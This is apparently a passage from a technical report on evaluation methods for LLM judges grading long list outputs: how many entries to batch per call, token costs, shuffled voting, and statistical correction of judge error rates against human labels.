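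In a test on 15 tasks with two answers each, a human evaluator repeated 720 of the checks and disagreed with the verifier on 35. A developer of the grading programs reviewed the disagreements with the evaluator and attributed 27 to human error. Three were mistakes by the verifier, four came from page text that the automated retrieval couldn't capture, and one came from conflicting sources. Counting the verifier's mistakes and the retrieval failures as errors gives an accuracy of 99.0%.

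That figure is probably somewhat too high because the review covered only disagreements, so any mistake shared by the human evaluator and the automated verifier still counts as correct. Without the review, their agreement was 95.1%. Even so, the evaluator made nearly four times as many of the errors identified in the review as the verifier did, which suggests that people also struggle to check long answers.

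RAND's finding that splitting a rubric often made grading worse is compatible with this result because the setups differed. RAND had a model rewrite rubrics for overall quality, while most checks in Mind2Web 2 concern concrete facts, and people revised each grading program in two stages. Building the benchmark this carefully took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task, which makes sense for a test that many researchers will reuse but not for a single list.

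### A procedure for a list of 100 entries

A simpler procedure can borrow from all three designs. It assumes that a reference list exists.

| Step | What to do | Errors it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse | Split the output into numbered entries | Entries that the judge skips without anyone noticing |
| 2. Remove duplicates | Merge repeated entries and record how many there were | Double counting |
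| 3. Align | Pair each entry with at most one reference entry, using a key | False matches and unnoticed omissions |
| 4. Apply exact rules | Compare numbers, dates and links in code | Judge errors on easy items |
| 5. Judge the rest | Send about ten numbered entries per call | Skipped items, lost places and drifting standards |
| 6. Confirm | Check that every entry has exactly one readable verdict, and resend the others | Missing or unreadable verdicts |
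| 7. Total | Calculate the scores in code | Miscounting |

Suppose the list of 100 entries contains four duplicates and six entries with no counterpart in the reference. Rules settle 60 of the remaining 90, and the judge checks the other 30 in three calls. At an error rate of 3.5%, it would make about one mistake on average, compared with 3.5 if it had graded all 100.

The real gain may be smaller, because the items that rules can't settle are usually the harder ones. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, rules that settled everything except the ambiguous items would have removed only about a fifth of the errors. Statistical correction can reduce the bias that the remaining errors cause in the totals.

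The entries left for the judge are also likely to be wrong more often than the rest. In *Ko-WideSearch*, agents failed most often on cells with open-ended text, and usually got dates and names right. The judge's false positive rate therefore matters more after step 4 than it would on the full list.

Rule-based grading can also be wrong. WideSearch requires an exact text match for countries in the concert table, so an agent that writes "USA" could be marked wrong if the reference has "United States". A safer rule accepts exact matches, rejects clear differences such as a wrong year, and passes everything else to the judge. *Ko-WideSearch* reduces the problem by using the same comparison routine, which allows for differences in format, to build the answer key and to grade answers.

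Step 2 catches only duplicates that look alike after this kind of clean-up. "New York City" and "NYC" may remain separate entries until step 3, where both point to the same reference entry. The program should then count one as a match and the other as a duplicate, rather than match the second to a different reference entry.

Numbering the entries makes step 6 possible and also prevents some failures. In *BatchPrompt*, Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024) found that models could leave out an answer when a prompt separated its items only with dashes. A batch of 16 items, for example, could produce 15 answers. If the answers aren't numbered either, software can't tell which one is missing, and every verdict after the gap may be attached to the wrong entry.

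Without a reference list, step 3 can't show what is missing, and the judge needs evidence for each entry, such as the page the agent cited. That evidence can be much longer than the entry, so smaller batches or separate calls are safer.

### What each design costs

Suppose each of the 100 entries takes 200 tokens, including its reference value, and the instructions take 500. The table compares the input needed to check every entry once.

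| Design | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One joint call | 1 | 20,500 |
| Ten entries per call | 10 | 25,000 |
| One entry per call, without the full list | 100 | 70,000 |
| One entry per call, with the full list each time | 100 | 2,050,000 |

Repeating the full list in separate calls takes 100 times as many tokens as one joint call, and the gap widens as the list grows. With 1,000 entries, a joint call would take about 200,000 tokens and separate calls about 200 million. Focus Sentence Prompting has this overhead because it repeats the whole translation for every sentence.

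Caching can reduce the price when every prompt begins with the same text, because some providers store the processed version and charge less to reuse it. If reused text is charged at a tenth of the normal price, the two million tokens would cost about as much as 223,000 at full price. This works only if the instructions and the list come first, in the same order each time, and the number of the entry to check comes last. Shuffling the list between calls would lose most of the saving. Caching doesn't improve accuracy, because the judge still has the full list in its context.

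Repeating the list has little benefit when an entry makes sense by itself. For other entries, a short list of names may provide enough context. With 500 tokens of names in every prompt, 100 separate calls would take 120,000 tokens.

The seven-step procedure uses fewer tokens than any design in the table because the judge sees only 30 entries. Grading them in three calls of ten entries each takes 7,500 tokens. Grading them three times in different orders takes 22,500, only slightly more than one joint call on the full list.

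### How many entries per call?

In an early test of batching, *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) put several questions in each prompt and found similar or better accuracy on ten datasets, with much lower costs. Its batches were small, however, with at most six questions each.

Lin and colleagues tested much larger batches, using yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset. GPT-4 answered 90.6% of 320 questions correctly when it received one per call, 87.8% with 32 per call and 72.8% with 64. The task was question answering rather than grading, but each item needed only a short verdict, as in steps 5 and 6.

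Their token counts show why large batches are rarely worth the risk. The counts imply that each prompt contained about 1,060 tokens of instructions and examples, plus 143 for each question. Answering the 320 questions one at a time took about 385,000 input tokens, compared with 56,000 in batches of 32 and 51,000 in batches of 64. Doubling the batch size from 32 to 64 therefore saved 5,000 tokens but lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. Batches of ten would have taken about 80,000 tokens, which is already 79% less than separate calls.

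For some kinds of grading, even two items per call can be too many. In *BatchGEMBA*, Larionov and Eger (2025) had five models list the errors in translations and compared the resulting scores with human ones. Going from one translation per call to two lowered the correlation for every model. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34, and to 0.02 with 16 translations per call. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.46 to 0.34 and then stayed fairly stable, at 0.30 with 16.

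Unreadable output affected at most 0.3% of the translations GPT-4o graded, so it can't explain the model's decline. A correlation near zero could mean the model attached its error lists to the wrong translations, but Larionov and Eger didn't test this. The GPT-4o results cover only English-to-German translation, where the texts were whole paragraphs.

A likely reason for the larger losses is that the judge has to write an open-ended list of errors for each translation but only one word for a yes-or-no question, so the number of items is a poor guide to how much it has to write. All five models are also fairly old. The judges in Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) lost little accuracy on rubrics that averaged up to ten criteria, and most of the models that labelled tweets did nearly as well with 100 tweets per call as with one.

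For short entries that need a single verdict, about ten per call is a cautious starting point. It captures most of the savings and stays well below the sizes at which older models became unreliable. Error lists, long entries and agent logs are better graded one per call, since Peng and colleagues found that even recent judges lose accuracy when they check several criteria at once on long outputs. These are rules of thumb, and a trial on a few dozen labelled entries can show whether a particular judge stays accurate with larger batches.

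### Shuffled orders and repeated votes

If an entry's position affects its verdict, grading it in several positions and taking the majority verdict can cancel some of the error. Lin and colleagues shuffled each batch before every round of voting. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on BoolQ, which was 90.6% with separate calls.

| Questions per call | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
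| 16 | 89.1% | 89.4% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| 32 | 87.8% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| 64 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 82.8% | 86.3% |

Voting recovered most of the loss at 64 questions per call but made little difference at 16. The test had only 320 questions, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, voting recovered much less of the loss in the largest batches. With 160 items per call, seven rounds of voting raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 72% to 77%, compared with 91% for separate calls.

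Voting helps when a judge is usually right about an entry and its mistakes vary between rounds. If each vote has an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 90% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. On BoolQ with 32 questions per call, nine votes raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 70% to 78%, still well below the 87% it reached with one question per call.

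Shuffling can't remove a bias that affects every position. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the small Qwen judge accepted more criteria throughout the rubric when it graded them together. Votes from such a judge would mostly be biased in the same direction in any order, and their agreement would make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

Lin and colleagues also reduced the number of votes needed by having the model label each answer "confident" or "not confident" and removing a question from the batch after two consecutive confident answers that agreed. About 80% of questions needed only two rounds. Removing the easy questions also shrank the batches, which may have made the remaining questions easier to answer. With 64 questions per call, accuracy reached 89% after seven rounds, higher than with nine rounds of ordinary voting.

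Even so, starting with smaller batches was better. Seven rounds at 64 questions per call used 126,000 tokens, while three rounds at 32 used 105,000 and reached 90%.

Newer results also suggest using votes sparingly. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting made recent judges more reliable at checking rubrics, but that each extra vote helped less than the one before. A practical rule is to grade every batch in two different orders and add a third vote only where the verdicts differ. If they differ on 10% of entries, this takes an average of 2.1 votes per entry instead of three. Entries that still get mixed verdicts are good candidates for human review.

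### What separate verdicts miss

Checking entries separately can't reveal faults in the result as a whole. Two entries may both be correct but name the same company in different ways. Two claims in a report may contradict each other even though a source supports each one. A list may contain no wrong entries but leave out half the answers. A report may contain only true statements and still not answer the question, as with the earlier long report on simulating an electric field.

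Aligning the agent's answer with a reference list catches most duplicates and omissions, but it can discard information. For example, the concert task asks for the shows in chronological order, but joining the rows by date ignores the order in which the agent listed them. The published grading criteria don't include a separate check of the order, so an agent could list the concerts in random order and still get full marks.

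A separate check of the whole set should cover these faults, starting with those that code can test. Software can count the entries, look for repeated keys, confirm the order and add up prices. The budget check in *Mind2Web 2* needs the whole set, because the price of one piece of furniture doesn't show whether the total is too high.

The judge can then answer the remaining questions, preferably one per call:

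- Do any entries refer to the same thing?
- Do any entries contradict each other?
- Is anything missing that the question clearly requires?
- Does the output as a whole answer the question?

The judge rarely needs the full text to answer the first three questions. A list with only each entry's name and main facts might take 20 tokens per entry, or 2,000 in total instead of 20,000. The judge needs the full output for the last question, because a summary could hide poor organisation or make a weak argument look stronger.

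False alarms are a particular risk when a judge looks for contradictions. A list of 100 entries contains 4,950 possible pairs, so a judge that wrongly flags one pair in 1,000 would report about five false contradictions. Code can narrow the search to entries that share a date, place or name. The judge should list flagged pairs by entry number so that a second call can check each pair separately.

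These checks can still miss problems. Most of the models in the translation study by Almaghout and colleagues were poor at noticing omissions, and a judge that searches a long text in one pass may report only some of the faults. A finding of no duplicates or contradictions is therefore less reliable than 100 separate verdicts that each entry is correct. The results are best reported separately, for example as 94 correct entries, two duplicates, one contradiction and five known omissions, because a single combined score would hide which figures came from a thorough check.

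## How can the remaining errors be measured and corrected?

Even a careful grading procedure leaves some wrong verdicts. Researchers can estimate how many by having people label a sample of the same items. They can then correct the average score, though not the individual verdicts. Both steps must account for set size, because a judge's error rates may differ between short and long lists.

### One agreement figure can hide a size effect

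Suppose a benchmark has 90 lists of 10 entries and 10 lists of 200. The judge is right on 97% of the entries in the short lists and 80% of those in the long ones. A researcher who labels one random entry from each list will agree with the judge on about 95% of them, because nine in ten labels come from short lists. But the long lists hold 2,000 of the 2,900 entries, so the judge's accuracy over all entries is about 85%.

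Overall accuracy can also stay the same while the judge gets worse at catching errors. A judge with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10% is right 92.5% of the time when half the entries are correct. If its false positive rate triples to 30% on longer lists, but 90% of the entries in those lists are correct, it is still right 92.5% of the time.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of systems either. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a judge with an agreement rate of r can misstate a system's average by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 97% agreement, two systems must differ by more than six points before their order is certain to be right. In one of the paper's tests, Llama 3 70B correctly answered 79% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, but using its answers as the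 answer key scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

### A validation study at four set sizes

A direct test starts with, say, 1,000 entries that people have labelled, 800 correct and 200 wrong. The judge grades all of them in sets of 1, 10, 50 and 200. Each set of 10 or more has four correct entries for every wrong one, because the surrounding entries can change how strict the judge is. The entries are in a new random order on each pass, so no entry always comes last or beside the same neighbours. The entries in a set should all answer the same question, because the judge would be less likely to confuse unrelated entries than those in a real list.

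The table shows invented results for one pass, with 95% intervals.

| Set size | Calls | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 96% (94–97%) | 9% (6–14%) |
| 10 | 100 | 95% (93–96%) | 10% (7–15%) |
| 50 | 20 | 91% (89–93%) | 12% (8–17%) |
| 200 | 5 | 85% (82–87%) | 15% (11–21%) |

These intervals assume that errors are independent. That assumption is least safe in the bottom row, where one call in which the judge loses its place could spoil a fifth of the data. Twenty passes at that size would give 100 calls, and the researchers could then calculate the intervals by resampling whole calls instead of single verdicts. But extra passes don't replace extra entries, because every pass reuses the same 1,000 entries.

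The false positive rates for sets of 10 and 200 entries have overlapping intervals, but testing the same entries at both sizes makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, of the 200 wrong entries, the judge rejects 14 in sets of 10 but accepts them in sets of 200, and does the reverse with four. The false positive rate then rises by five percentage points, with an interval of about one to nine. With different entries at each size, the interval would have run from about −1.5 to 11.5, and the rise could have been due to chance.

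The researchers should also grade some sets twice in the same order to measure how many verdicts change when set size stays the same. They should count missing or unreadable verdicts separately. The design shows whether set size affects accuracy in practice, but not which aspect of set size reduces it.

### Correcting a measured share

If p is the true share of correct entries, the earlier formula for m, the share that the judge accepts on average, can be written as

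m = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

To recover p, subtract the false positive rate and divide by the difference between the two rates:

p = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Kim and colleagues used this correction on their counts of matching criticisms. The correction works even if the share of correct entries differs between the validation set and the lists to be graded. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this by varying that share. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's continuous scores, was off by 14 points when the share was 30% or 70%.

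The correction requires the judge's two error rates to be the same in the validation study as in the real grading. If the rates change with set size, each size needs its own pair of estimates.

### Two equal systems and a false gap

Suppose two agents each get 80% of their entries correct. Agent A returns lists of 10 entries, Agent B returns lists of 200, and the judge has the error rates in the table above.

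| | Agent A | Agent B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Share the judge accepts | 78% | 71% | 7 points |
| Corrected with the rates for each size | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Corrected with the rates for sets of 10 | 80% | 71.8% | 8.2 points |

For Agent B, the judge accepts 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of entries. Correcting this with the long-list rates gives the right value, (0.71 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15) = 80%. Using the short-list rates instead gives (0.71 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 71.8%, so a correction that ignores set size widens the false gap.

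Removing the gap adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected share, which is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where n is the number of entries the judge graded, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct entries in the validation study. With 2,000 entries per agent and the study above, the uncorrected gap would be 7 points, give or take 2.7, which looks like a clear difference. The corrected gap would be zero, give or take about five. Agent B's 2,000 entries come from only ten lists, so clustered errors could widen both intervals further.

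The formula also shows how best to split labels between correct and wrong entries. When 80% of entries are correct and the judge is equally accurate on both kinds, the best split is four correct entries for every wrong one. The paper recommends starting with a small pilot, such as ten entries of each kind, and using its results to choose the split.

### When the two rates are close

Statisticians call the difference TPR − FPR Youden's J. The correction divides by J, so it multiplies every error in the measured share by 1/J. A one-point error becomes 1.2 points when J is 0.85, 2.3 points when J is 0.44 (about the value for GPT-4o-mini in *Causal Judge Evaluation*), and 10 points when J is 0.1.

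If a judge has a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, its expected measured share lies between 45% and 55%, however good the system is. If chance pushes the measured share to 57%, the corrected share is an impossible 120%. When the TPR equals the FPR (J = 0), no formula can recover the true share, because the verdicts carry no information about it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a real case in which Mistral Large judged the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions. The judge did not see the final answers. J was 0.38 for Qwen's reasoning but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

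| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction was precise but wrong, and the separate one was too imprecise to be useful. The difference in J came from the models being judged, not from list length, but the formula would fail the same way if J differed between short and long lists.

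The paper recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, with intervals. A shared correction can still be wrong when the interval for the difference includes zero. This happened on mathematics questions, where the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind although the models were practically tied. For lists, the equivalent check would be to report J at each set size.

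### Adjusting with a labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average over all entries and adds the average difference (human labels minus the judge's verdicts) on a random sample of those entries, so it doesn't need to divide by J. Suppose the judge accepts 71% of Agent B's 2,000 entries. In a random sample of 200 of them, it accepts 70% and people accept 79%. Adding the nine-point difference to 71% gives an estimate that people would accept 80% of all the entries.

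A refinement called PPI++ gives the verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, with large random samples, PPI methods give more precise estimates than the correction formula. In the biology case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too high.

PPI needs new labels for each system because the labeled sample has to represent the output being graded. The correction formula can reuse one validation study for many systems, as long as the judge's error rates don't change. For an agent that returns lists of very different lengths, researchers can sample separately from short and long lists, then weight the results by the number of entries in each group.

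### How many labels can a judge save?

If people label 200 of an agent's 2,000 entries, PPI++ makes those labels as informative as about 500 labels for Agent A and 300 for Agent B. The judge's lower accuracy on long lists therefore makes its verdicts less useful even after the bias is gone. With unlimited verdicts, PPI++ would multiply the effective number of human labels by nearly 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. This limit is about 3.1 for Agent A and 1.6 for Agent B.

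Dorner and colleagues prove that the multiplier can't exceed two under these conditions:

- both the human label and the judge's verdict are yes or no;
- people label a uniform random sample;
- the method gives an unbiased estimate and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the items;
- the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right.

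The last condition holds when a judge assesses a system at least as capable as itself. It doesn't hold for either agent in the example, because both are right 80% of the time, while the judge agrees with the labels on 94% of Agent A's entries and 85% of Agent B's. If Agent A improved until 96% of its entries were correct, the judge's agreement would be about 95%. The limit would then apply, and the multiplier would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6 even though the judge hadn't changed, so judges save the least labelling on the best systems.

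In experiments with 2023 and 2024 models, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two.

Checking an entry against a reference is usually easier than finding the entry, so a judge with a good reference list may be able to exceed the limit. For example, if it makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the limit rises to a factor of four. Sampling separately from different groups of items can also help, but in the researchers' tests at the frontier, using the judge's verdicts still rarely saved more than a factor of two.

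### Accepting a little bias

Shen and colleagues use constrained maximum likelihood, which introduces a small bias but reduces random error. Maximum likelihood finds the combination of failure rate, TPR and FPR that makes the observed labels and verdicts most probable. With few human labels, that combination can include implausible error rates, so the constrained version limits the search to a range that the labels support. If the judge caught 16 of 20 labelled failures, for instance, the search would cover only TPRs between roughly 67% and 87%.

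The method was tested on estimating the error rate of a toxic-comment classifier and the share of unsafe replies from a chatbot. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the best comparable methods. A stratified version, which estimates separate rates for groups of items sorted by the judge's confidence, lowered the error by up to about 23% on the first task and 30% on the second. Mean squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so getting a 30% reduction by adding labels would take about 40% more of them.

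The gains were largest when labels were scarce. If the range allowed for the judge's error rates excludes the true values, more data does not remove the resulting bias, so an unconstrained method does better with enough data. When failures are rare, the most damaging mistake is misestimating how often the judge flags good outputs.

Grouping by set size instead of confidence would suit a judge that gets worse on long lists. Shen and colleagues didn't test this, and very small groups would have too few labels to estimate each pair of rates.

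### A regression that includes set size

Separate estimates for each set size don't cover sizes the study didn't test. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a framework that could fill the gaps. It models each score as the sum of effects from the grader, the system that produced the output, the question and the output's length. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

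Their examples don't include set size, but it fits the same framework:

log-odds of acceptance = a + b × x + c × log₁₀(n) + d × x × log₁₀(n),

where x is 1 for a correct entry and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the set size. The coefficient c describes how the false positive rate changes with size, and c + d does the same for the true positive rate. A curve through the invented rates for 10 and 200 entries predicts a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 14% for a list of 100. The model assumes a smooth change, so it would be misleading for a judge that copes with 60 entries and collapses at 70.

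The framework can also explain why graders disagree. In one example, an ordinary agreement score was below zero, which suggests that the graders barely agreed. The model showed that the automated graders were consistently harsher, and agreement rose substantially once it removed this difference. Dubois and colleagues used simulated data throughout, so their examples show how to use the method but aren't evidence about real judges.

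### What if the human labels are wrong?

All these methods treat human labels as the truth, and a few labeling mistakes can seriously distort the estimated error rates. Suppose 80% of entries are correct, the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, and people mislabel 3% of entries at random. Of the entries people label as incorrect, 11% are actually correct, and the judge rightly accepts most of those. Its FPR therefore appears to be 19% instead of 10%. The corrected score would be 78.2%, the share of entries people would label as correct, instead of the true 80%.

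If people and the judge make the same mistakes, the judge will look better than it is. This could easily happen with ambiguous entries, and a larger sample wouldn't reveal it.

The four-size study uses the same label for an entry at every set size, so wrong labels can distort its error rates but can't create a size effect if the judge's verdicts stay the same. If a study instead labels short and long lists separately, and people make more mistakes on the long ones, the judge will seem to get worse with size even if it doesn't.

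People can be very inconsistent graders. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked 28 people to each grade 40 introductory programming assignments in two batches of 20. Agreement on correctness, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on readability, elegance and documentation was below 0.1. Without telling the graders, the researchers repeated one assignment from the first batch in the second. Of the 22 people who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades again.

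Those grades required more judgement than checking a venue against a reference, so the figures are probably too pessimistic for simple factual lists. The figures are more relevant to reports and rubrics, since even LongJudgeBench's annotators often disagreed about research reports.

### Long sessions and long texts

The order in which items are rated affects people's scores as well as models'. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people rated the same five items in different orders. The two weakest items scored lower when they came later, and the best scored slightly higher. Raters may have avoided extreme scores early on in case a better or worse item followed.

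Annotator fatigue may also be a problem. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports signs of it after about an hour. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled text in batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in batches six and seven, while agreement between the annotators fell. The longer runs suggest that annotators were repeating labels without much thought, although the texts in later batches could also have been more alike.

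Grouping similar entries might help human labellers score more accurately, even though the judge's validation sets need shuffling. *SimGrade* (Johnson-Yu, Bowman and colleagues, 2021) studied 199 graders of introductory programming exams. The graders' scores typically differed from expert scores by 7.5 percentage points, but the errors were smaller when one of the previous three answers resembled the current one. This evidence is a correlation, and the researchers tested their grouping methods only in simulation.

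High agreement between annotators can be misleading when texts are long. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) compared two annual evaluation campaigns. In the 2019 campaign, annotators' scores for long documents matched their scores for the individual segments less well, yet annotators agreed with each other more than in 2020. The paper suggests that the amount of text overloaded the annotators and they fell back on similar "safe" scores, which would mean that the higher agreement came from less careful judging.

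To limit these problems, two people can label each entry independently, in sessions of under an hour, and a third can resolve disagreements. Each session should mix entries from short and long lists so that fatigue doesn't mainly affect one kind. Repeating a few entries without telling the labelers will show how consistent each person is.

### Do smaller units improve agreement?

Splitting a long text into smaller units improves agreement between raters on some criteria but not others. *LongEval* (2023) found that people agreed more about whether a long summary was faithful to its source when they judged it unit by unit and averaged the results. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long answers to medical questions, found the same for correctness. But for relevance, agreement was 0.71 when experts rated the whole answer and only about 0.3 when they rated smaller parts, on a scale where 1 is perfect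 agreement. This is because the relevance of a sentence depends on the rest of the answer, which is usually not needed to judge whether the sentence is true.

Averages can also hide disagreement about the parts. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), annotators who saw whole documents agreed less on the scores for individual segments than on the document averages, where alpha was still only 0.186. Human labels that are good enough for comparing average scores may therefore be too unreliable for testing a judge's verdicts on individual items.

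People don't always need to label every unit of a long output. *CQA-Eval* found that labelling only some of the sentences gave comparable results at half the cost. For a list of 200 entries, they can likewise label a random sample, but measuring the judge's accuracy at that size still requires it to grade all 200 together.
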